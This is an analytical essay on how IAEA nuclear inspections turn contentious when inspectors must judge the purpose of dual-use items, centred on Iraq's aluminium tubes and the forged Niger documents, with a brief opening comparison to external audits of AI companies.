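# Politicized inspector judgment when verification must assess intent, from Iraq to Iran and AI audits

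## What nuclear inspectors verify and where questions of purpose arise

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, uses inspections, measurements, cameras, seals and laboratory analysis to check that nuclear material declared peaceful stays in peaceful use. These checks are called nuclear safeguards. Most of the agency's inspection work rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspection. The work is extensive and mostly routine. In October 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the previous year and worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according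 to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*.

The best-known disputes over inspection, in Iraq before the 2003 war and in Iran from 2002 on, have been about what ambiguous equipment, experiments and buildings were for, rather than about this routine. Governments with a great deal at stake fought over the inspectors' answers. The outside assessors who now examine whether artificial intelligence (AI) companies keep their systems safe enough may face a similar difficulty, because auditing permitted work requires interpreting it. One old argument for banning a dangerous activity outright is that inspectors then only have to find it, without judging what it is for.

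### What a state owes and how inspectors check it

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it controls them. It keeps national accounts of the material, describes its facilities to the IAEA and admits inspectors, who take their own measurements. The IAEA must protect commercial secrets and request only the information it needs. Safeguards do not cover ore in the mine or the mill. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, if it tells the IAEA first. The prohibition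 therefore covers only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives.

The main tool is material accountancy, which is stocktaking. The operator divides a plant into "material balance areas" and keeps books for each. At intervals everyone stops and measures what is actually there, and the calculation is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock.

Suppose a storage facility opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. Its books show 90 kg. If inspectors measure 89.7 kg and their instruments are accurate to within 0.5 kg, the missing 0.3 kg is within measurement error. If they measure 81 kg, they have a serious problem, because the missing 9 kg exceeds the IAEA's "significant quantity", its yardstick for the amount that could make a bomb. Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives the thresholds as 8 kg of plutonium,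 or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium.

At a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is one reason the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras. But inspectors can quantify this uncertainty. Under the 1972 model, the technical conclusion of an inspection is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy.

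Nuclear accountancy can only check what a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and the IAEA began looking for activities that states had not declared. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that states may choose to accept. Hibbs (2015) explains in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* that the protocol gives the IAEA information about the whole fuel cycle, including research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit places beyond the declared sites and take swipe samples, which can reveal microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Under the older agreements, the IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared location, but it largely avoided doing so because states regarded the request as confrontational.

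Specialists distinguish between checking a declaration's correctness (whether it is accurate) and its completeness (whether it includes everything it should). The IAEA holds that the basic safeguards agreement already authorizes and requires it to check both. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) disputes this and denies that decisions by the IAEA's governing body can settle the question.

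### Who decides

The IAEA's Secretariat (the Director General and staff) inspects and reports, while the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, judges the reports and decides how to respond. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred" and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force.

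Non-compliance, the key word in this chain, has no agreed meaning. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, takes it to mean a material breach, one that goes to the heart of the agreement. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists six states that the Board had found in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

It is also unclear who is supposed to determine non-compliance. Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General when Iran's secret enrichment work came to light, declined to call it non-compliance and left that judgment to the Board. Hibbs recounts that Iran later argued from Article XII.C that only inspectors could determine non-compliance, and pointed out that their reports never used the term. Neither the IAEA nor other states accepted the argument.

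Another dispute was whether the Board must report to the Security Council, as the Statute's "shall" suggests, or has a choice. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement provides that the Board "may" report when the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. Carlson interprets "may" in light of the negotiating history. The drafters doubted that inspectors would ever find a state in possession of a bomb, so they wanted the Board to be able to act on well-founded suspicion. However, he does not think uncertainty alone is enough. On his reading, the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the state must have a fair chance to explain itself.

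### Missing material, purpose and intent

Governments can put three questions to the inspectors, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Is nuclear material missing?
2. What was a particular item or activity for, if it is dual-use, that is, if it has both a weapons use and a legitimate civilian or conventional military one?
3. What does the government mean to do?

Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium illustrates the difference between measuring material and judging its purpose. Before Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Bomb material is enriched to around 90 percent. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors with access could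 weigh the containers, sample them and report whether the 440 kg is there. They have not had that access since the strikes, and in November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place. This is a serious gap in measurement, and regaining access to the facilities would do much to close it.

Weighing Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, even to the gram, cannot establish why Iran produced it, because the same stockpile could serve several purposes. Highly enriched uranium can fuel research reactors and ships as well as bombs, and a government might also want it as a bargaining chip. Iran has long denied seeking a weapon. It is even harder to establish whether Iran's leaders would ever order the last steps to a weapon, since they may not have decided.

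The 1972 model safeguards agreement defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". An inspector who finds 9 kg of plutonium missing therefore does not have to show what became of it. The phrase does not help an inspector who finds a high-speed camera or a workshop full of precision tubing, because no nuclear material is missing from the accounts.

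Analysts disagree about how far inspectors should look beyond nuclear material. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009), the physicist James Acton argues that the IAEA attaches importance to a state's intentions, which its inspectors do not and cannot assess. As a result, he writes, debates about enforcement become irresolvable disputes over ambiguous activities, and decisive action becomes less likely. He wants the Board to respond to what a state has done. New Paradigms Forum's *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* argues instead that someone must analyse purpose, because otherwise a state can claim that any dual-use technology is lawful as long as it is under safeguards, and that only work on an actual weapon breaks the rules. Carlson takes a middle position. He thinks the treaty's references to peaceful "purposes" allow the IAEA to judge an intended use, but only from the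 available facts.

Acton seems right about intent. His case is harder to make for purpose, because his remedy depends on rules that a state can break by an act alone, and the NPT's central prohibition is not obviously such a rule.

### The gap between Article II and Article III

Article II of the NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards meant to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. The prohibition covers all the work of making a bomb, but the inspection system developed around nuclear material.

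Weaponization, the work beyond obtaining fissile material that goes into designing and building a weapon, falls in between. A state could simulate a nuclear explosion on a computer and test a system for setting off conventional explosives at many points at once. This might well be a step towards manufacture under Article II, but it requires no nuclear material, so material accountancy would not detect it. Governments dispute how far the IAEA may investigate such work, some of which is also dual-use. Carlson (2018), in *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards*, accepts that these activities can be ambiguous in isolation but argues that they become less so when considered with everything else known about the state. That is plausible, but the finding then rests on an assessment of all the evidence, which two competent people can read differently.

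Even the legal link between the two articles is unsettled. The Carnegie Endowment's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009) reports Acton as saying that states had not agreed whether breaking a safeguards agreement also violates the NPT. He wanted them to declare that it violates Article III.

### Why judgment has grown since 1991

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared material, assuming that any secret programme would have links to the declared one that accountancy would detect. Iraq's secret programme had no obvious links, and Carlson attributes the growth of expert judgment to this failure. The IAEA can use probability calculations to decide how often and in what way to inspect declared material, but it has no list of undeclared activities to sample from. Analysts have to work out how a given country could obtain weapons material and what signs each route would leave, then look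 for those signs in satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and intelligence from other governments. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe four stages in this evolution, the latest being the present "state-level concept", under which the IAEA designs its inspections around a country as a whole.

Russia and some other states object that the approach lets the Secretariat judge them subjectively and gives it no reliable protection against forged information. Carlson answers that inspectors use information only to decide where to look, and can test a claim about a particular location by going there. That is a good answer for a claim that a building contains centrifuges, but a much weaker one for a claim about the purpose of an experiment ten years ago, because inspectors may find an empty room, and even the original equipment might not show what the experiment was for.

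The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this change. When the Secretariat has finished evaluating a state with both agreements in force and found no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 2024, the IAEA reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. For 61 others, it drew a narrower conclusion that covered only declared material.

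Carlson thinks the broader formula is too strong. He would have the IAEA say only what it has established, which is that it found no indications of undeclared material or activities. Readers of "no indications found" can ask how hard inspectors looked, whereas "all material remained in peaceful activities" is a statement about the country and about purpose. Safeguards inspections had found no indications of Iraq's programme before 1991 either. Carlson also suggests that a small group of trusted experts review how the Secretariat reaches its decisions in particular cases.

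### The 1946 proposal

The first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy tried to remove the question of purpose altogether. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international authority should own and run every intrinsically dangerous operation, from uranium mines to plutonium production. They reasoned that if nations may mine uranium for peaceful use, inspectors have to find out what each mine's output is for, which is very hard. If only the authority may mine it, then for nations "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal", and a new national mine is a danger signal by itself. Evasion would still be possible, but they thought a forbidden operation would be far easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one. They also conceded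 that the line between dangerous and safe activities "is not sharp and may shift from time to time", so the authority would have to keep redrawing it. Acton (2009), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It*, found his own case for judging actions over intentions in the plan. Governments never adopted the plan, and the NPT system left mines and reactors in national hands.

### Four meanings of "politicized"

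Once governments need an answer about purpose, they have reasons to influence or discredit it. The charge that inspection has become "politicized" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- Pressure on inspectors: a government leans on the Secretariat to reach, soften or withhold a conclusion. After ElBaradei had challenged the American case for war in Iraq, US officials repeatedly told him that the IAEA was a technical agency with no business in diplomacy, as Hibbs relates. One could see that as pressure or as a fair point about his job.
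- Partisan information: a state with an interest in the outcome supplies intelligence that is selective, wrong or forged. Iran has consistently made this complaint about the evidence against it. The information may still be true, so the test is what the inspectors could confirm for themselves.
- Political decisions on findings: the Secretariat reports the facts and the Board, which consists of governments, acts on them with other aims in view. Carlson holds that Iran's non-compliance had been obvious for over three years when the Board finally found it in 2005, and blames the delay largely on the effort to negotiate a settlement.
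- Accusations of bias: someone says that the inspectors are partial. A June 2026 item on Grossi, Mehr News Agency's *گروسی*, described his approach as biased and political while reporting his statement that inspectors lacked access to Iran's declared sites other than the Bushehr power plant. The label has no bearing on whether they had access.

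## Iraq's aluminium tubes: a dispute about purpose, 2001 to 2004

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. Inspectors had been out of Iraq since December 1998. By then the IAEA had dismantled the country's nuclear weapons programme, under Security Council resolutions that barred Iraq from nearly all nuclear work. The tubes contained no nuclear material, so material accountancy did not apply, and the agencies had to judge why Iraq wanted them. By October 2002 most American agencies had concluded that Iraq meant to use the tubes to enrich uranium, and that conclusion became the main support for the official view that Iraq was rebuilding its bomb programme.

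### The order and the two explanations

The agencies obtained samples of the tubes when a shipment bound for Iraq was seized abroad, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission to find out why the prewar intelligence on Iraq was wrong. The tubes were 81 millimetres in diameter and made of 7075-T6, an unusually strong aluminium alloy. Iraq had also asked suppliers for tight tolerances, so a tube could deviate only slightly from the specified dimensions.

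Strong, precisely made tubes can serve as the rotors of gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the rotor wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in the uranium-235 that a bomb needs. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them. The alloy attracted attention because a rotor has to survive these speeds without bursting.

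Iraq said the tubes were casings for an 81 mm artillery rocket. The IAEA (2003) set out this account in a written report to the Security Council on 27 January 2003. In the mid-1980s Iraq had imported a large number of 81 mm rockets with combustion chambers of high-strength aluminium, and fired most of them in its war with Iran. It then decided to copy the rocket and bought 160,000 tubes for the purpose in 1988 and 1989. These had no anodized coating to protect them from corrosion, and bad storage and weather ruined most of them. Iraq salvaged about 20,000 and made roughly 13,000 into rockets. In 2000 it began looking for replacements through private traders, this time specifying anodized tubes.

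### The dispute among American agencies

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main body of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets, and so did the State Department's intelligence bureau. The two sides disagreed about nearly every physical feature of the tubes.

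| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Argument for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for a rotor | Makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared the same use in 1996 |
| Diameter | Able to enrich uranium, though inefficiently | Identical to that of Iraq's existing rocket, the Nasser 81 |
| Wall thickness | Comparable to some early centrifuge designs | Identical to that of the Nasser 81, and too thick for a good rotor |
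| Tolerances | Far tighter than a rocket seemed to need | Looser than Iraq's own earlier centrifuge specifications; inexperienced engineers often over-specify when they copy a design |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, supposedly a sign of high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 without the tight tolerances |

Calculation could test part of the dispute. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that a rotor of the tubes' diameter could enrich uranium, but only inefficiently. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had built a prototype centrifuge with German help and a carbon-fibre rotor that had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with the aluminium rotors to produce material for one weapon a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, which together could have produced 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, or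 about 1.7 grams per machine. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that the only designs it had built without extensive foreign help were old-fashioned aluminium ones. This argument was reasonable for a poor country under sanctions, but it was weaker on the engineering, because one of the two old designs the CIA relied on had never worked beyond a pilot plant. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee later found the CIA had been wrong to say the tubes' dimensions matched those of the other, a published design from the 1950s.

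Experiments did not settle the dispute, and one former senior official told the WMD Commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". A CIA contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had confused failures of the test equipment with failures of the tubes. The contractors issued a correction, and the CIA concluded from it that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department did not accept the corrected result either.

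All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA emphasised this to policymakers. But the agencies, including the CIA, also agreed that the tubes could be used in rockets. Deciding which use was more likely required comparing the two, and the agencies that favoured centrifuges had hardly looked at the rocket. The Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies, which reassured the CIA. Yet their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. Iraq had probably copied the Nasser from an Italian rocket, the Medusa. In early September 2002, the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion to get the Medusa's specifications because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

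The CIA also treated Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story". This suspicion was fair, because Iraq had deceived inspectors about its nuclear programme before. But if analysts treat evidence for rockets as evidence of a cover story, no discovery about rockets can count against centrifuges. The Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove.

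The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, meant to give the considered view of all the agencies, called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was restoring its nuclear programme. The Energy Department dissented about the tubes but accepted the wider conclusion, citing weaker evidence such as attempts to buy magnets and uranium. Its analyst later conceded to the Commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting", but maintained that nobody had put political pressure on the department. Neither the Commission nor the Senate committee found evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, although three Democratic senators thought that public statements and repeated requests for revision amounted to pressure. The Energy Department's reluctance suggests that a political climate can affect a technical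 body without anyone instructing it.

### How the IAEA weighed the evidence

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. Unlike the American analysts, they could inspect the rockets themselves. By late January 2003 they had visited the production and storage sites, taken samples of tubes, interviewed staff and begun reviewing Iraq's contracts with the traders. They confirmed that Iraq had a programme for making 81 mm rockets and found that the tubes' specifications appeared consistent with it. The tubes were "not directly suitable" for centrifuges, though Iraq could have modified them. In its report of 27 January, the IAEA therefore concluded that the tubes were, on the face of it, for rockets, but left open whether Iraq might have intended to modify them later.

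That reservation was necessary because a real rocket programme made Iraq's account possible but would also have been a very good cover. So the inspectors turned to the tubes' tight tolerances, which the rocket explanation accounted for least well. On 14 February, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), ElBaradei told the Security Council that he had asked Iraq to explain them. The day before, inspectors had privately interviewed a senior Iraqi engineer connected with the tubes, according to an IAEA update (2003).

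While investigating the tubes, inspectors also found documents on purchases of carbon fibre, a material Iraq had once used for centrifuge rotors. The fibre's specifications did not appear to match those a rotor would need, and inspectors then saw it being used for other purposes. ElBaradei reported this as a provisional conclusion and said they would keep investigating.

For the final stage, the IAEA assembled a team of international experts in centrifuge manufacture. Iraq handed over design documents, procurement records, minutes of committee meetings and samples. The team used these and the interviews to reconstruct the origin of the tolerances, as ElBaradei explained on 7 March in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraqi engineers had derived the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their first copies did not work well. Over the following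 years the project stalled repeatedly and passed through a series of committees, each of which changed the specifications.

This explained why a crude rocket might have such exacting specifications without any nuclear purpose. But most of the evidence came from Iraq, which had a strong motive to produce a convincing story. To invent one, Iraq would have had to make years of contracts, drawings and minutes agree with one another, with the engineers' accounts and with the rockets in the warehouses. That would have been difficult, though a determined government might have managed some of it.

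The team also judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the considerable redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges. Another possibility was that Iraq would make its own rotors by flow forming, in which a machine stretches metal into a tube over a spinning core. Iraq still had plenty of high-strength aluminium from the 1980s and knew how to prepare the blanks, but its flow-forming machines were poor. Although the IAEA thought it highly unlikely that they could consistently meet the tolerances for centrifuges, it planned to watch every capable machine with cameras around the clock.

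ElBaradei's conclusions on 7 March varied in strength. He said investigators had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. He also said that the attempted imports "were not likely to have been related" to centrifuges. In his closing summary this became "no indication" that Iraq had tried to import tubes for enrichment, and the United Nations (2003) put that version at the top of its press release. "Not likely" is more informative because it gives the experts' assessment of the rival explanations, whereas "no indication" could equally describe an investigation that had barely begun. ElBaradei added that the IAEA would keep investigating.

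### Powell's reply

The American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the tubes to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), he acknowledged that they were suited to rockets but said that Iraq could adapt them for centrifuges, as some experts believed. He connected them to a claim about intent, saying, "We have no indication that Saddam Hussein has ever abandoned his nuclear-weapons program" (PBS, 2003).

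On 7 March Powell answered ElBaradei, citing new information from a European country where Iraq had tried to buy tubes (White House, 2003). He said Iraq was demanding material properties and tolerances stricter than the norm for rocket motor casings "by a factor of 50 percent or more", and that the European country's experts had concluded that the specifications "cannot be justified for unguided rockets".

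Powell's claim and ElBaradei's finding could both have been true. Powell compared the tolerances Iraq requested with normal practice, whereas the IAEA had traced why Iraq requested them. An engineer who copies a foreign rocket without understanding which dimensions matter may well demand more precision than the rocket needs. The tolerances would therefore be evidence of a centrifuge programme only if they were more typical of one than of a badly run rocket programme. The Energy Department had already found them odd for either use, since turning the tubes into rotors would have required substantial alterations that removed much of the precision Iraq had paid for.

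Powell said he was pleased that the issue would stay open, while Iraq's representative told the Council that the inspectors had proved there were no banned weapons. ElBaradei's finding was "not likely", with more work to follow, so each government could quote part of it. He had not said that the case was closed or that he had proved a negative.

### Magnets and forged documents

Centrifuges can also use strong magnets in the bearing that holds the rotor in place. Iraq had been buying magnets since 1998 and declared twelve designs. The IAEA traced the magnets Iraq had already acquired to missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. Its centrifuge experts examined drawings and samples and established that none of the declared magnets could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing.

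Iraq's plan to make its own magnets was harder to judge. Iraq had signed a contract for a production line in June 2001. The experts thought replacing imports was a reasonable economic motive, but that Iraqi engineers probably knew how to make magnets suitable for centrifuges. The line had not arrived, and Iraqi documents and interviews indicated that the contract would lapse. Inspectors could test existing magnets against a bearing design, but they could only monitor a future factory in case it made different ones.

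The uranium allegation rested on documents describing a sale by Niger. The intelligence reports behind it mentioned 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. According to the WMD Commission, an Italian journalist gave a set of documents to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted them that month. The CIA did not examine them critically for months. On 28 January 2003, Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

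The IAEA received copies of the documents from the United States, compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from the government of Niger, and quickly found that they were forgeries. According to the WMD Commission, the documents had flawed letterheads, forged signatures, misspellings, incorrect titles for officials, and a citation of an out-of-date law. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. ElBaradei announced the finding on 7 March, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to Kerr. Governments had supplied inspectors with false information, whether or not those governments believed it.

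The IAEA could establish that the letter was not authentic because it gave the wrong weekday for its date, cited a superseded law and carried a forged signature. Anyone with a calendar and some real letters could check this without judging what Iraq wanted. There was no comparable test for the tubes. A working rocket, a set of committee minutes and a wall thickness poorly suited to centrifuges each made centrifuges less likely, but all three were compatible with a secret plan to modify the tubes later. The IAEA had to judge how well each explanation fit all the evidence, and a government that was more suspicious of Iraq from the start could look at the same evidence and remain unconvinced.

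In its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), written after the war began, the IAEA called the specific allegations unfounded but said it could not conclude from a forged contract that Iraq had never sought uranium.

The high explosive HMX is useful both in quarries and in nuclear weapons. Iraq said it had blended 32 tonnes of HMX into industrial explosives, mostly for cement plants. Inspectors reviewed the paperwork and took samples at the sites, and found no sign of any other use. But the explosive was gone, and they had no technical means of confirming how much had been used in quarries.

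### The verdict after the war

The IAEA was still formally investigating the tubes when it withdrew its staff on 17 March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. It estimated that it would have needed another two to three months to give credible assurance that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme.

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported findings on the tubes that agreed with the IAEA's, according to the WMD Commission. The group concluded that the purchases were "best explained by" the rocket programme, and it found no evidence of any programme to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminium rotor. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, said that making a rotor from the tubes was possible but impractical. He also thought rockets would have been a poor cover story, since Iraq had trouble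 importing anything. Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 mm in diameter, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them in its rocket work.

Some of the evidence still raised doubts about whether Iraq needed such precise tubes. The group found drawings showing that Iraq had previously made rockets from tubes that fell short of the new specifications. In the last months before the war, it was accepting inferior home-made tubes while still trying to buy excellent ones abroad. The group attributed the tighter specifications largely to bureaucratic pressures. The head of military industry made unreasonable demands and wanted quick results, and his engineers were afraid of being blamed for rejected parts. They had no time to find out why the rockets were inaccurate, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help. Some asked for tighter specifications to look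 effective. Another reason was that a military committee had decided to return to the original Italian design.

The Senate committee's report of July 2004 was harder on the American agencies, concluding that the information they already had indicated the tubes were for rockets. It also found that the intelligence on the magnets did not suggest a nuclear use. By 2005 CIA analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, although the agency had not published a reassessment. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and found a record of the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turning down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium.

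So the IAEA had judged the purpose of the tubes correctly after about three months of inspections, which is evidence against the view that inspectors can never reliably say what an ambiguous item is for. The WMD Commission went further, calling the problem largely technical, one "where the critical facts were known or knowable". That seems right about the tubes' fit with the Nasser 81, which could be measured, but it is too confident about purpose as a whole. The Survey Group had captured documents and could question Iraqi officials after their government had fallen, and its best explanation still left some questions unanswered.

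The inspectors also had advantages that are often missing. The innocent explanation involved a physical product that they could handle and compare with the tubes. Iraq had kept its records and, under the threat of invasion, was letting inspectors into every site they asked to see. Inspectors would have much less evidence for judging the purpose of an experiment done years earlier in a building since demolished.

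### A breach of sanctions in either case

Iraq broke the rules by trying to buy the tubes, whatever they were for. The IAEA noted in its written report of 27 January that paragraph 24(a) of Security Council resolution 687 banned the supply to Iraq of components for arms. ElBaradei repeated this to the Council the same day, in a statement also published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, and said that the attempt was clearly prohibited. On 7 March he again reported that many of Iraq's efforts to buy goods, including magnets and tubes, had violated the sanctions. Iraq effectively conceded the violation by saying the tubes were for rockets, since a rocket casing is a component of a weapon.

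The embargo was a bright line, a rule whose breach can be established from an act or a quantity without asking what it was for. The inspectors could therefore report a violation in January while their experts were still working on the tolerances. Yet the public argument was almost entirely about purpose, because the seriousness of the violation depended on what the tubes were for. Few people would have supported invading a country for buying parts for short-range rockets, but some governments saw a revived bomb programme as a reason for war.

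Whether the tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuge rotors, the sanctions had blocked the imports, as the Carnegie Endowment noted.

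## Iraq's burden of proof and the pressure on its inspectors, 1991 to 2004

The embargo that blocked the tubes was part of a much wider ban. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council forbade Iraq almost all nuclear work, including peaceful work, so inspectors in 2003 did not have to separate lawful work from unlawful. Their job was difficult because Iraq had to show it no longer had a weapons programme, and governments disagreed about how much evidence would be enough.

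### The programme that safeguards missed

The secret programme that IAEA inspectors missed before 1991 was well funded and aimed to build a small nuclear arsenal. Iraq preferred to make bomb material by electromagnetic isotope separation. In this method, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve into its own collector. Iraq was also developing centrifuges. The IAEA later judged that Iraq had been at or close to success with both methods, although it had produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material and still had significant problems to solve before it could finish a first bomb.

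Inspectors uncovered the programme after the war, despite Iraqi resistance. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying separation equipment. In September the IAEA seized documents that revealed the extent of the programme, and Iraqi forces then held the inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium from the country. But only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, did Iraq admit that it had begun a crash effort after invading Kuwait in 1990 to make a bomb from research reactor fuel, which was then under IAEA safeguards.

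### What the Security Council forbade

The Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material, their components, or any related research, development, support or manufacturing facilities. It had 15 days to declare all such items it owned. The IAEA would take custody of the material and destroy, remove or disable the rest. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would do the same for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles with a range above 150 km.

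Those terms still allowed a civilian nuclear programme. In August 1991, after Iraq violated them, the Council adopted *Resolution 707* (1991), which told Iraq to halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The halt would last until the Council found Iraq in full compliance with both resolutions and the IAEA found it in full compliance with its safeguards agreement.

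A ban this broad made detection easier. A trace of radioactivity may mean very little in a country with working reactors, but in Iraq it could help inspectors decide where to look. The IAEA sampled rivers, canals and lakes for radioisotopes, and in its December 2002 survey it detected the isotopes Iraq was allowed to use in medicine. The IAEA said this confirmed the method's sensitivity.

The ban helped less with ordinary industrial goods. A machine tool is not a nuclear activity, so Iraq could own one as long as it was not part of a weapons programme. The Council dealt with much of this problem by listing goods that needed review. Between May 2002 and March 2003, the IAEA completed 9,965 reviews of proposed sales to Iraq and found prohibited items in 9, other listed items in 69, and nothing on the list in 8,734. Reviewers could therefore use the list to settle most contracts without judging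 Iraq's intent, though a few dual-use purchases still needed closer assessment.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and American and British air strikes followed. During the inspectors' four-year absence, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by Hans Blix. In *Resolution 1441* (2002), adopted unanimously, the Council declared Iraq already in "material breach" and gave it a "final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration, including programmes it said were unrelated to weapons. Inspectors gained the right to immediate access to any site and to private interviews with anyone, inside or outside Iraq, as the inspectors chose.

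Paragraph 4 became the most contested part of the resolution. It provided that false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration "and" failure to comply and cooperate fully would constitute a further material breach, which the Council would then assess.

### Proving that a programme had ended

By December 1998 the IAEA had concluded that no key disarmament issues remained in the nuclear field. It had found no sign that Iraq retained any physical capability to produce useful amounts of weapons material. It was still unsure how far Iraq had got with weapon design and centrifuges, because documents were missing. It also did not know how much foreign help Iraq had received, and it lacked evidence that Iraq "had abandoned definitively its nuclear programme".

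Records could in principle have answered the first two questions, but it is hard to imagine what would have answered the third. In January 2003 Iraq said it would pass laws against the banned activities, as the IAEA's monitoring plan had long required. Passing them would have met an outstanding obligation, but it would have been poor evidence of what Saddam Hussein planned to do once inspectors left.

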